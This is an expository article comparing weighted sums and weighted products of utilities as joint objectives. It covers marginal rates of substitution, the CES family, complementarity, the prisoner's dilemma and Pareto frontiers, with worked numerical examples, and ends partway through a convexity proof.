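# Adding or Multiplying Utilities: Weighted Sums and Weighted Products as Joint Objectives

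## Two ways to combine utilities into one objective

A compound objective combines the utilities of several agents into a single number to maximize. Such objectives come up wherever one decision affects several parties who want different things. Engineers, for example, need one before they can compute how to share out water or road capacity. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) warn in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* that the choice of formula often carries unjustified assumptions. Decision theory and game theory mostly use two formulas, one that adds the agents' utilities and one that multiplies them.

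### Sums and products

A utility is a number that expresses how much an agent favors an outcome. Game theorists mostly use the kind that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, which covers gambles as well as certain outcomes. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) illustrates it with a Mr. Smith, who may know that he will get a Buick tomorrow, or only that a coin toss will decide between a Buick and a Cadillac. If Smith's preferences among such prospects meet a few consistency conditions, some utility function gives the coin toss exactly the average of the two cars' utilities. His utilities therefore express more than the order of his preferences. But doubling them all, or adding ten to each, would not change any of his choices, so they have no natural unit or zero. This becomes a problem only when someone tries to combine them with another person's utilities.

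For two agents with utilities u1 and u2 and weights w1 and w2, the formulas are:

weighted sum = w1·u1 + w2·u2

weighted product = u1^w1 · u2^w2

Each additional agent adds one term to the sum or one factor to the product. The weights are positive numbers for how much each agent counts, and writers commonly choose them to add up to 1.

Suppose a planner must choose between giving two people utilities of 9 and 1, written (9, 1), and giving them 4 each, written (4, 4). With both weights equal to 1, a planner who adds utilities picks (9, 1), by 10 to 8, while one who multiplies them picks (4, 4), by 16 to 9. They disagree because a sum changes with the absolute gains and losses, whereas a product changes with the proportional ones. Moving from (4, 4) to (9, 1) raises the first person's utility by 5 and lowers the second's by 3, so the sum rises by 2. The same move multiplies the first person's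 utility by 2.25 and the second's by 0.25, so the product falls to about 0.56 of its original value.

Unequal weights can reverse either choice. Suppose the first person has weight w and the second 1 − w. The weighted sum for (9, 1) is 1 + 8w, which exceeds 4 when w is above 0.375. The weighted product is 9^w, which exceeds 4 when w is above about 0.63. The planners disagree when w is between those two values, as it is with equal weights, and choose alike when it is outside them. Raising the first person's utility by one unit raises the sum by w, whereas raising it by one percent raises the product by about w percent.

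The logarithm of the weighted product is w1·log u1 + w2·log u2. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the sure outcome with the largest product also has the largest weighted sum of logarithms. Multiplying utilities is therefore equivalent to adding them after compressing high utilities much more than low ones. When outcomes are uncertain, it matters whether one averages before or after taking logarithms.

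Economists call the sum the utilitarian or additive objective. The product is called Nash welfare, the Cobb–Douglas form, or, when the weights add up to 1, the geometric mean. Telecommunications engineers, who adopted it to control data rates, call it proportional fairness.

A product of utilities is 0 if any one of them is 0, however large the others are, so a planner who multiplies prefers (1, 1) to (1000, 0). Multiplying also gives two negative utilities a positive score, since −3 times −3 is 9, so anyone who multiplies must first choose a zero point below every outcome worth considering. Adding requires no such choice, because moving a person's zero shifts all the totals by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

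### One objective for everybody, or one for each player

A planner or a team with a shared aim maximizes one objective for everyone, but a player in a game can also keep his own objective and include other players' payoffs in it. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) study objectives of this kind in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*. In the additive version, each player maximizes his own payoff plus α times the payoffs of the others. The concern weight α is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for a player who values another's payoff as much as his own. The multiplicative version replaces each payoff with its logarithm. For two players, this is equivalent to maximizing one's own payoff times the other's payoff raised to the power α.

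Players with blended objectives can still disagree. Suppose α = 1/2 and the options are again (9, 1) and (4, 4). Under the additive blend, the first player values (9, 1) at 9.5 and (4, 4) at 6, while the second values them at 5.5 and 6. Under the multiplicative blend, the values are 9 and 8 for the first player and 3 and 8 for the second. The first player therefore prefers (9, 1) under both blends, and the second prefers (4, 4). Their objectives coincide only at α = 1, where each player maximizes the planner's unweighted sum or product.

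The payoffs combined in a joint objective must measure only what each player gets for himself. If a player's utility already covered everything he cares about, including how his neighbor fares, adding the neighbor's payoff would count the neighbor's outcome twice.

Xu and colleagues favor the product because they consider it fairer. They argue that strictly adding utilities might require a healthy person to give a kidney to a stranger, because the stranger would gain much more than the donor would lose. This example is weak support for multiplying, which could require the same donation. Suppose the donor's utility is 10 and the stranger's is 1, and both would be 8 after the operation. The sum rises from 11 to 16 and the product from 10 to 64, so a planner who multiplies has, if anything, a stronger reason to demand the kidney. Multiplying protects the worst-off person, who here is the stranger.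 It protects the donor only if the planner sets each person's zero at their utility before the operation, so that a donor who loses by it falls below zero.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, connect the planner's objective with the players' own. They define a game's selfishness level as the smallest fraction of the total welfare that one would have to offer each player for the players to stick to the planner's best outcome by themselves.

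### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

"Stick to by themselves" has an exact meaning in game theory. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) defined an equilibrium point, now called a Nash equilibrium, as a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players may choose among their moves at random, with probabilities they set themselves.

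This definition doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium is good for the players. One way to assess that is the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. If (9, 1) and (4, 4) are the only options, both lie on the frontier, so the frontier doesn't determine which to choose. If (3, 3) were also an option, it would lie off the frontier, because (4, 4) is better for both people.

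The best-known equilibrium that misses the frontier belongs to the prisoner's dilemma. Two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, had a pair of colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in early 1950. Their fellow mathematician Albert Tucker then supplied the story to explain it to psychologists at Stanford. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) tells it, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each of them freedom for testifying against the other. If both confess, both serve a reduced term, and if both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Staying silent is cooperation with the other suspect, and confessing is defection. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, player 1's first in each cell, the game looks like this:

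| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in either case, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for player 2. Two selfish players therefore defect and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Each player needs to know only his own payoffs to see that defecting is better for him.

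Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, because in every other cell a player who is cooperating would do better to defect. It is also the only outcome off the Pareto frontier. The table can also be read as a game in which both players start at 2 and each decides whether to give up 1 so that the other receives 2, which selfish players never do.

A planner who could pick any cell would choose mutual cooperation under either formula. The sums are 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defection and 4 for mutual defection, and the products are 9, 4 and 4. But a planner who adds utilities would prefer a lone defection to mutual defection, while one who multiplies them would be indifferent between the two.

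These payoffs are all positive, which matters for the product. Nash's article contains a game with the same structure, the second of its six short examples. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each player −1, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player gets −10. The product of the two players' payoffs is therefore 1 for both mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

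The Nash equilibrium and the Nash product are largely unrelated ideas. The equilibrium describes players who act separately, each on his own objective, and its definition doesn't combine their utilities. The product picks out an outcome for people who can make a binding agreement. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the proceedings of a seminar held when Nash received the Nobel prize, lists them as separate contributions, the equilibrium to non-cooperative game theory and the product to cooperative game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium is (2, 2) and the largest Nash product is at (3, 3), in the opposite corner of the table. Both ideas can appear in a single formula, as when *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) computes the Nash welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium.

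### Where the formulas come from

Adding is the older practice in ethics. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham called the community a "fictitious body" and defined its interest as "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". A later chapter describes how to calculate the balance of pleasure and pain, including after-effects, for each person an act affects, and then add up the balances. Bentham did not expect people to follow this procedure before every moral judgment, but he thought they should keep it in mind and come as close to it as they could.

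That procedure counts everyone's balance without weights. The economist John Harsanyi introduced them in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), which supported the utilitarian formula with a theorem deriving the weighted sum from assumptions about rational choice under risk. According to Harsanyi, whether the weights have an objective basis or depend on value judgments is determined by how much one knows about the individuals.

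The weighted product entered economics as a formula for production. In the spring of 1927, the economist Paul Douglas plotted the labor, capital and output of American manufacturing from 1899 to 1922 on logarithmic paper. Douglas (1967), in *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, recalls that the output curve ran between the other two, a quarter to a third of the way from labor to capital. A weighted product produces this pattern because a logarithmic scale turns it into a weighted sum. The mathematician Charles Cobb suggested the formula, and in a paper published in 1928 the two men fitted it with exponents of about 0.75 for labor and 0.25 for capital. Neither claimed to have invented the function. Douglas credited the English economist Philip Wicksteed, while Biddle (2012), in *Retrospectives*, traces it to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell and finds the novelty in the statistical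 estimation. Replacing labor and capital with people's utilities turns the function into a welfare formula.

Nash reached the product without any of this, in an undergraduate paper for a course in international economics. According to Kuhn and colleagues, he did not yet know that game theory existed. The paper concerns two equally skilled bargainers who can cooperate in more than one way. Nash set each bargainer's utility at 0 if they failed to cooperate, listed a few conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet, and proved that only the point that maximizes u1·u2 meets them. The result describes what two rational people should expect from a negotiation, and the product was only later used as a planner's measure of welfare.

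In the published article's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions without money. In Nash's solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, and their sum would rise from 17 to 18, the highest that any trade of these goods allows. Maximizing the sum would therefore leave the ball with Bill, though adding the gains requires Bill's and Jack's units to be comparable, which Nash did not assume. The product would fall to 56 if Bill kept the ball, because giving it up lowers his gain of 14 by a seventh but raises Jack's gain of 4 by a quarter.

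## How each rule trades one person's utility for another's

A planner who lowers one person's utility to raise another's accepts some rate of exchange between the two, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. Hicks and Allen (1934) proposed the term in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I* for a consumer's choice between goods, and defined it as the quantity of one good that would just compensate for losing a small unit of another. In a compound objective, utilities replace goods, and the rate is the amount of person 2's utility that the planner would give up for one more unit of person 1's.

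### Marginal rates and indifference curves

To find the rate, suppose u1 rises slightly and u2 falls by just enough to leave the objective unchanged. Each unit of u1 adds w1 to the weighted sum, and each unit of u2 is worth w2. The changes therefore cancel if u2 falls by w1/w2 for every unit that u1 rises:

rate for the sum = w1/w2

For the weighted product, call the objective W. Its derivative is w1·W/u1 with respect to u1 and w2·W/u2 with respect to u2. Dividing one by the other removes W:

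rate for the product = (w1/w2) · (u2/u1)

*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for a method of training AI assistants. The objective multiplies the user's welfare by a score for the assistant's welfare, so a gain in the assistant's score raises the objective more when the user's welfare is already high.

With equal weights, a planner who adds utilities always trades them one for one. A planner who multiplies them would do the same at (4, 4), but at (9, 1) she would give up only a ninth of a unit of person 2's utility for another unit of person 1's, and at (1, 9) she would give up nine units. With any weights, both rules have the rate w1/w2 when the two utilities are equal, so they differ little when the utilities are nearly equal. The product's rate is also fixed in percentage terms, since she would always give up about w1/w2 percent of person 2's utility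 for a 1 percent gain in person 1's.

An indifference curve joins the outcomes that an objective ranks as equally good, and the marginal rate is its steepness. The sum's curves are parallel straight lines. With weights of 1, the line through (4, 4) runs from (8, 0) to (0, 8), while the product's curve through (4, 4) also contains (1, 16), (2, 8), (8, 2) and (16, 1). On the product's curve, raising person 1's utility from 1 to 2 lowers person 2's by 8. Person 2's utility then falls by an average of 2 for each unit person 1 gains between 2 and 4, half a unit between 4 and 8, and an eighth of a unit between 8 and 16.

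This curve approaches both axes without touching them, because every outcome on an axis has a product of 0. A planner who multiplies is therefore indifferent between (1, 0) and (1000, 0), although the second outcome is much better for one person and no worse for the other. If every available outcome leaves somebody at zero, she is indifferent among all of them.

The product is also sensitive to small errors in utilities slightly above zero. The utilities (1000, 0.001) have a product of 1, the same as (1, 1), but if person 2's utility were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the product would double. The same error would hardly change the sum. Multiplying therefore requires accurate utilities for the people who are worst off.

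### The family that contains both rules

Both formulas belong to a family of objectives with one additional number, r, which can be anything up to 1:

W = (w1·u1^r + w2·u2^r)^(1/r)

This formula, whose weights add up to 1, is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form. According to *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020), Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it to economics in a 1961 paper on how firms substitute capital for labor.

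At r = 1 the formula is the weighted sum. It is undefined at r = 0, where the exponent 1/r divides by zero, but it approaches the weighted product as r approaches 0. This is because u^r is close to 1 + r·log u when r is near 0. Since the weights add up to 1, the expression in brackets is about 1 + r·(w1·log u1 + w2·log u2), and its logarithm is about r·(w1·log u1 + w2·log u2). Raising the expression to the power 1/r divides that logarithm by r, which leaves the logarithm of the weighted product.

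Some papers, such as *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020), leave out the weights. W then grows without limit as r falls toward 0, but by the same factor for every outcome, so the ranking of outcomes still approaches that of the product.

When r is far below 0, W depends mostly on the smallest utility. At r = −10, for example, 9^r is less than a billionth while 1^r is 1, so person 1's 9 contributes almost nothing to the value of (9, 1). With equal weights, this value is about 1.07. As r goes to minus infinity, W becomes the smaller of the two utilities, whatever the weights.

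The marginal rate for the whole family is:

rate = (w1/w2) · (u2/u1)^(1−r)

If the ratio u2/u1 rises by one percent, the rate rises by about 1 − r percent. Hicks and Allen defined the elasticity of substitution as the percentage change in the ratio divided by the percentage change in the rate, measured along an indifference curve. In the CES family it is therefore 1/(1 − r) everywhere, which is why the family is named for its "constant elasticity of substitution". The elasticity is infinite for the sum, 1 for the product and 0 for the minimum.

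The elasticity also describes how a planner responds when the available tradeoff changes. If the options form a smooth frontier, a planner picks the point where the amount of person 1's utility she is willing to give up for one more unit of person 2's equals the amount she has to give up. When the amount she has to give up falls by one percent, a planner with an elasticity of 2 raises the ratio u2/u1 by about two percent, while one who multiplies raises it by one percent.

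The choice between (9, 1) and (4, 4) shows how the verdict changes along the family. The weights in this table are equal:

| r | Elasticity | Marginal rate at (9, 1) | Value of (9, 1) | Value of (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | infinite | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1/3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 (product) | 1 | 1/9 | 3 | 4 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 1/2 | 1/81 | 1.8 | 4 |
| minus infinity (minimum) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

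A planner with r = 1/2 is indifferent, and anyone with a lower r chooses (4, 4). Preferring (4, 4) is therefore a reason to reject the sum, but it doesn't single out the product.

Each value in the table is the utility that, if both people had it, would be as good as the original pair under that rule. For example, a planner who multiplies would consider (3, 3) exactly as good as (9, 1). Anthony Atkinson, an economist who studied inequality, applied this idea to incomes. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains that he measured inequality as the proportional gap between the average income and the equal income that would produce the same welfare. For (9, 1), this measure is 0 under the sum, 0.4 under the product and 0.8 under the minimum. The inequality-aversion parameter in Atkinson's family of measures equals 1 − r, so it is 0 for the sum, 1 for the product and infinite for the minimum.

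Network engineers call the same family alpha-fairness. They add up u^(1−a)/(1−a) over all users, or log u when a = 1, and their parameter a is also 1 − r. It is unrelated to the concern weight α, although engineers usually write it as α too. *Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation* (2019) uses the CES form instead of this sum.

The CES exponent is easy to misinterpret. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) combine a player's own reward with the other player's in a CES formula, and write that players ignore inequity when the exponent is 0. But under their formula, players ignore inequity when the exponent is 1, and an exponent of 0 gives the product.

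### What singles out the family, and the product within it

*Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) lists several general conditions for a joint objective, including continuity and equal treatment of all agents. Another is that a comparison of two outcomes should not depend on agents who have the same utility in both. The only objectives that meet the full list are the unweighted CES objectives, which include the product, and others that rank outcomes identically to one of them.

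The minimum fails the condition about unaffected agents. Suppose person 1 would get 5 from one option and 3 from another, while person 2 gets the same from both. The minimum is higher for the first option if person 2 gets 10, but the options tie if person 2 gets 1. Under the sum and the product, the first option is better in both cases.

Zhu and colleagues also require the objective to be 0 whenever either party's welfare is 0, a condition they call zero-dominance. This excludes every r above 0. At r = 1/2 with equal weights, for example, (1000, 0) has a value of 250, compared with 1 for (1, 1). They base their case for the product on zero-dominance, symmetry and the condition that gains always count. But the harmonic mean, at r = −1, also meets all three conditions, so they don't determine the choice. Within the family, only the product keeps the same ranking when somebody's utility is expressed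 in a different unit.

Most of these formulas also require non-negative utilities. *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (2024) assigns a value of minus infinity to any outcome with a negative component. Wei and colleagues needed a formula that worked for agents who sometimes lose points, so they applied the CES formula to gains and losses separately and subtracted the result for losses from the result for gains.

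This repair has odd consequences for fairness. At r = 1/2 with equal weights, a loss of 4 for each player scores −4, but a loss of 8 for one player and none for the other scores −2. This exponent therefore favors unequal losses, even though it favors equal gains. When r is 0 or below, any mixture of one gain and one loss scores 0, so (10, −1) scores the same as (1, −10).

### Giving away tokens

To see what the elasticity means in practice, suppose someone has 100 tokens and can pass any number of them to another person. Each token she keeps adds 1 to her own utility. She puts a weight of 0.6 on her own utility and 0.4 on the recipient's, which corresponds to a concern weight α of 2/3. A person without tokens has a utility of 0.

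If a token is also worth 1 to the recipient, a giver who adds utilities keeps all 100, because a token adds 0.6 to the weighted sum if she keeps it and 0.4 if she gives it away. If a token is worth 3 to the recipient, giving it away adds 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so she gives all 100. She switches from keeping every token to giving every token away when a token's value to the recipient passes 1.5.

A giver who multiplies gives 40 tokens in both cases. If she gives g tokens and each is worth m to the recipient, her objective is:

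(100 − g)^0.6 · (m·g)^0.4 = m^0.4 · (100 − g)^0.6 · g^0.4

m only scales the whole expression, so it doesn't affect the best g. Peterson (2018) notes in *Cooperation in Subset Team Games* that a weighted product of two quantities with a fixed total is largest when the quantities are in the same ratio as their weights. Here that means keeping 60 tokens and giving 40. The recipient's utility is 40 if tokens are worth 1 to him and 120 if they are worth 3.

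Her marginal rate of substitution leads to the same answer. At the best gift, 1.5·(u2/u1) must equal m, the amount of the recipient's utility she could produce by giving up one unit of her own. The ratio u2/u1 is therefore 2/3 when m is 1 and 2 when m is 3. It triples when m triples, as an elasticity of 1 requires. Because the ratio changes in exact proportion to m, she gives the same number of tokens in both cases.

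For the other members of the family, the number of tokens given satisfies:

g/(100 − g) = ((0.4/0.6) · m^r)^(1/(1−r))

| r | Tokens given if each is worth 1 to the recipient | Tokens given if each is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 0 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 31 | 57 |
| 0 (product) | 40 | 40 |
| −1 | 45 | 32 |
| minus infinity (minimum) | 50 | 25 |

When tokens become more valuable to the recipient, the giver gives more of them if r is above 0 and fewer if r is below 0. She gives fewer below 0 because the recipient needs fewer tokens to match her utility. At the lower extreme of r, she only wants the two utilities to be equal, which takes 50 tokens in one case and 25 in the other.

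A giver who multiplies utilities gives 40 tokens whether each is worth 1 or 3 to the recipient. This may seem strange, since she values the world in which they are worth 3 more highly. Her gift stays the same only if the recipient has nothing else. If he already had a utility of 50 and she counted it, she would give 10 tokens when they are worth 1 to him and 30 when they are worth 3.

### Three meanings of "complements"

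People who favor multiplying utilities sometimes say that the product treats them as complements, while the sum treats them as substitutes. Whether this is right depends on the definition of complements. Simmons (1984), in *A Complement to Pearce on Complements*, remarks that there are perhaps more measures of complementarity than economists working on demand. Three of these measures matter here, and they give different answers for the product.

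The oldest definition of complements comes from Francis Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto. Two goods are complements if having more of one increases the marginal utility of the other, and competitors if having more of one decreases it. The test is the sign of the cross-partial derivative, which is how much the value of a little more u1 changes as u2 rises. This derivative is zero for the weighted sum. For the weighted product it is w1·w2·W/(u1·u2), which is positive. With weights of 1, raising person 2's utility from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the product if person 1 has 1, and 9 if person 1 has 9. It adds 1 to the sum in both cases.

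Judged by the cross-partial derivative, the product makes the two people's utilities complements and the sum makes them neutral. But taking the logarithm of the product makes that derivative zero without changing the ranking of sure outcomes. Raising person 2's utility from 1 to 2 then adds log 2, about 0.69, whatever person 1's utility is. Squaring the sum of two positive utilities also preserves its ranking, but makes the cross-partial derivative positive.

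Hicks and Allen rejected the Edgeworth–Pareto definition for this reason. If F is any increasing function, the cross-partial derivative of F(W) is:

F′(W)·W12 + F″(W)·W1·W2

Here W1 and W2 are the derivatives of W with respect to each utility, and W12 is its cross-partial derivative. The first term has the same sign as W12, but the sign of the second depends on how F curves. When F is the logarithm and W is a product, the two terms cancel. Choices among sure outcomes reveal only the ranking, so they can't reveal which F is right.

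The test becomes meaningful when something other than the ranking fixes the numbers, as happens under risk. A planner who maximizes the product's expected value may choose a different gamble from one who maximizes the expected value of its logarithm. Claims that multiplying makes people's utilities complementary in gambles, as it does in some versions of Ralph Keeney's multiplicative utility function, therefore need this definition.

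Elasticity avoids the problem because it depends only on the shape of the indifference curves. By this measure, utilities are perfect substitutes under the sum and perfect complements under the minimum, and the product lies between them. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II* (Hicks and Allen, 1934), Allen adds that when there are only two goods, they always count as substitutes, since someone who gives up some of one can stay equally well off only by getting more of the other. Complements in this sense require at least three goods. Elasticity is needed to support claims about how far a planner will depart from equality when one person's utility takes few resources to produce.

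The remaining definition concerns demand on a fixed budget. *A Consumer-Theoretic Characterization of Fisher Market Equilibria* (2021) defines one good as a gross substitute for another if demand for it rises when the other's price rises, and as a gross complement if demand for it falls. "Gross" means that the buyer is not compensated for the price change. *Monotone Comparative Statics for Equilibrium Problems* (2022) notes that economists traditionally say just "substitutes" when the buyer is compensated. *Revisiting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes* (2024) distinguishes the gross terms from the Edgeworth–Pareto kind of test, which applies to any function, not only to demand.

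Allen derived a formula for the effect of one good's price on demand for another. With the signs arranged so that a positive number means higher demand, it is:

percentage change in demand for good 1 when good 2's price rises by one percent = (share of the budget spent on good 2) × (elasticity of substitution − income elasticity of good 1)

The income elasticity is the percentage by which demand grows when the budget grows by one percent. It is 1 for a CES objective, because doubling the budget doubles the amount bought of each good. The right-hand side is therefore positive when the elasticity of substitution is above 1, negative when it is below 1, and zero when it equals 1.

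The product is thus the dividing case between gross substitutes and gross complements, in which demand for one good does not depend on the other's price. In the token example, the giver who multiplies keeps 60 tokens however cheaply she can raise the recipient's utility. At r = 1/2 she keeps 69 when the recipient's utility is expensive and 43 when it is cheap, so the two utilities are gross substitutes. At r = −1 she keeps 55 when it is expensive and 68 when it is cheap, so they are gross complements. Anyone inferring r from measured giving needs this definition of substitutes and complements, because experimenters observe how gifts change with the price of giving.

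Game theorists also speak of strategic complements, but these are actions, such as two firms' prices, and not utilities.

### People and goods

All these terms can apply to people's utilities within a compound objective or to goods within one person's utility, and which term applies in one case doesn't determine which applies in the other. *Factored Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives a flight and a hotel booking for the same day as an example of complementary goods, since neither is much use to a traveler without the other. Two outings on the same day are usually substitutes, but they can be complements if both are near the same distant place, because together they may justify the journey.

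The textbook also describes additive utility, in which a single agent's utility is a sum of separate terms for each feature of an outcome. This assumes that the agent's goods are neither substitutes nor complements. A planner who adds different people's utilities makes no such assumption about each person's own utility function.

Suppose a planner has four left shoes and four right shoes to divide between two people. Each person's utility is the number of complete pairs they get, so left and right shoes are perfect complements for both. A planner who adds utilities keeps the pairs together, because giving one person all the left shoes and the other all the right shoes would make the total 0. But she doesn't care who gets the pairs. Every division of complete pairs gives a total of 4, so the two people's utilities are perfect substitutes to her. A planner who multiplies utilities also keeps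 the pairs together, but she gives two to each person, because the product is then 4, compared with 3 if one person gets three pairs and 0 if one person gets all four.

*Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* examines markets where agents have Leontief utilities, meaning they want goods in fixed proportions, and the welfare objective can have any r up to 1. The CES formula can describe either one person's preferences over goods or the welfare objective that combines people's utilities, so a paper that mentions "CES utilities" may be about those preferences rather than fairness between people.

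Adding utilities can also lead to the same choice as multiplying them when each person's utility has diminishing returns. Suppose each person's utility in the token example is instead the logarithm of the number of tokens they have, so each additional token is worth less than the last. A giver who adds these utilities with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 maximizes 0.6·log(100 − g) + 0.4·log g. She gives 40 tokens, the same number as the giver who multiplied linear utilities. An observer can't tell from her gift whether she adds or multiplies without already knowing how much each token is worth to both people.

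## Which outcomes each rule selects

A planner who divides something between two people chooses a point on a Pareto frontier. The difference between the points she would choose by adding and by multiplying utilities depends on the frontier's shape, which in turn depends on how each person's utility grows with the amount they get. In the three cases below, both people start with a utility of 0 and get the same benefit from the same amount.

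### Three frontiers

Suppose first that there are 10 units to divide and each adds 1 to the utility of whoever gets it, so the frontier is the straight line u1 + u2 = 10. With equal weights, a planner who adds utilities is indifferent among all points on it, from (10, 0) to (0, 10). If person 1's weight rises to 0.51 and person 2's falls to 0.49, this planner chooses (10, 0), because every unit now counts for more if person 1 gets it. The same change moves a planner who multiplies utilities only from (5, 5) to (5.1, 4.9).

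Diminishing returns make the frontier bulge outward. If two people divide 100 units and each person's utility is the square root of the amount they receive, the frontier is a quarter circle, u1² + u2² = 100. With equal weights, both planners choose (7.07, 7.07). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the planner who adds chooses about (9.70, 2.43) and the one who multiplies chooses (8.94, 4.47). On this curve, a small gain in person 1's utility reduces person 2's by u1/u2 times as much, and each planner chooses the point where this ratio equals her marginal rate of substitution. With the unequal weights, that rate is always 4 for the sum, so person 1 ends up with four times person 2's utility. For the product it is 4·(u2/u1), which equals u1/u2 when person 1 has twice person 2's utility.

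On the quarter circle, both planners' choices change gradually with the weights. When person 1's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the planner who adds utilities moves to about (7.21, 6.93), and the planner who multiplies them moves to about (7.14, 7.00).

With increasing returns, the frontier bends inward. Suppose two people divide one unit and each person's utility is the square of their share, so the frontier is √u1 + √u2 = 1. Giving everything to one person produces a total utility of 1, while an even split gives each person 1/4, for a total of 1/2, the lowest on the frontier. A planner who adds utilities with equal weights would choose either corner, while one who multiplies them would choose the even split.

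| Frontier | Weights | Largest weighted sum | Largest weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 + u2 = 10 | 0.5, 0.5 | every point | (5, 5) |
| u1 + u2 = 10 | 0.51, 0.49 | (10, 0) | (5.1, 4.9) |
| u1² + u2² = 100 | 0.5, 0.5 | (7.07, 7.07) | (7.07, 7.07) |
| u1² + u2² = 100 | 0.8, 0.2 | (9.70, 2.43) | (8.94, 4.47) |
| √u1 + √u2 = 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| √u1 + √u2 = 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | (1, 0) | (0.64, 0.04) |

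In all three cases, as in the token example, the planner who multiplies divides the resource itself in proportion to the weights. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, person 1 gets 80 percent of it. The logarithm of a power of x is a multiple of log x, so her division is the same whether returns diminish or increase. The planner who adds does respond to returns, and at the same weights she gives person 1 about 94 percent of the resource when returns diminish and all of it in the other two cases. Whether it is better to respond to returns depends on the case. When small amounts of a resource are nearly useless, splitting it to be even-handed loses a lot of total utility.

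### Outcomes that no weights can select

Some outcomes on the Pareto frontier do not maximize a weighted sum for any choice of weights, but can maximize a weighted product. Suppose two people have weights w and 1 − w, and the options give them utilities of (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4). The weighted sums are 1 + 8w, 9 − 8w and 4. The larger of the first two is always at least 5, so adding never selects (4, 4). The weighted products are 9^w, 9^(1−w) and 4. With equal weights these are 3, 3 and 4, and (4, 4) has the highest product whenever w is between about 0.37 and 0.63.

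If the third option is (2.9, 2.9) instead, the weighted product never selects it either. Its product is 2.9 for every w, while the larger of the lopsided options' products, 9^w and 9^(1−w), is always at least 3.

A weighted sum can select an option only if it lies on or beyond the straight line between its rivals. The line from (9, 1) to (1, 9) passes through (5, 5), so no weighted sum selects (4, 4). The same test applies to the product on a graph of log utilities, where it becomes a weighted sum. There, the line between the two rivals passes through the point where both people have a utility of 3, so the product can select (4, 4) but not (2.9, 2.9). A planner who multiplies can therefore choose outcomes in a shallow dip in the frontier but not in a deep one. *Total utilitarianism is fine*, an online essay that defends adding, points out that a suitably weighted minimum can select any Pareto-optimal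 outcome. With equal weights, the minimum selects (2.9, 2.9).

Dips of this kind are common in games. *The Payoff Region of a Strategic Game and Its Extreme Points* (Tu and Juang, 2017) gives an example in which two players each have three moves and get (4, 4), (8, 2) or (2, 8) if their moves match, and nothing otherwise. No weighted sum selects (4, 4). The weighted product selects it only in a tie, when the weights are equal and all three outcomes score 16. With any other weights, one of the unequal outcomes scores more.

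Tu and Juang also prove that in any finite game, some combination of non-random moves maximizes the weighted sum, even when players can randomize independently. A planner who maximizes the weighted sum therefore never needs players to randomize.

### Why a product optimum is also a sum optimum

There are no dips when the set of available outcomes is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Dividing a resource with constant or diminishing returns produces a convex set, as does letting the planner choose among outcomes by lottery. On a convex set, any outcome that maximizes a weighted product also maximizes a weighted sum with weights w_i/u_i, where u_i is each person's utility at that outcome.

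To prove this, let p be the outcome that maximizes the product, with everyone's utility above zero, and let v be any other available outcome. Convexity allows the planner to move a small fraction of the way from p toward v. As she starts to move, the logarithm of the product changes at the rate:

w1·(v1 − p1)/p1 + w2·(v2 − p2)/p2

This rate can't be positive, or a small move would improve on p. Rearranging gives:

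(w1/p1)·v1 + (w2/p2)·v2 ≤ (w1/p1)·p1 + (w2/p2)·p2

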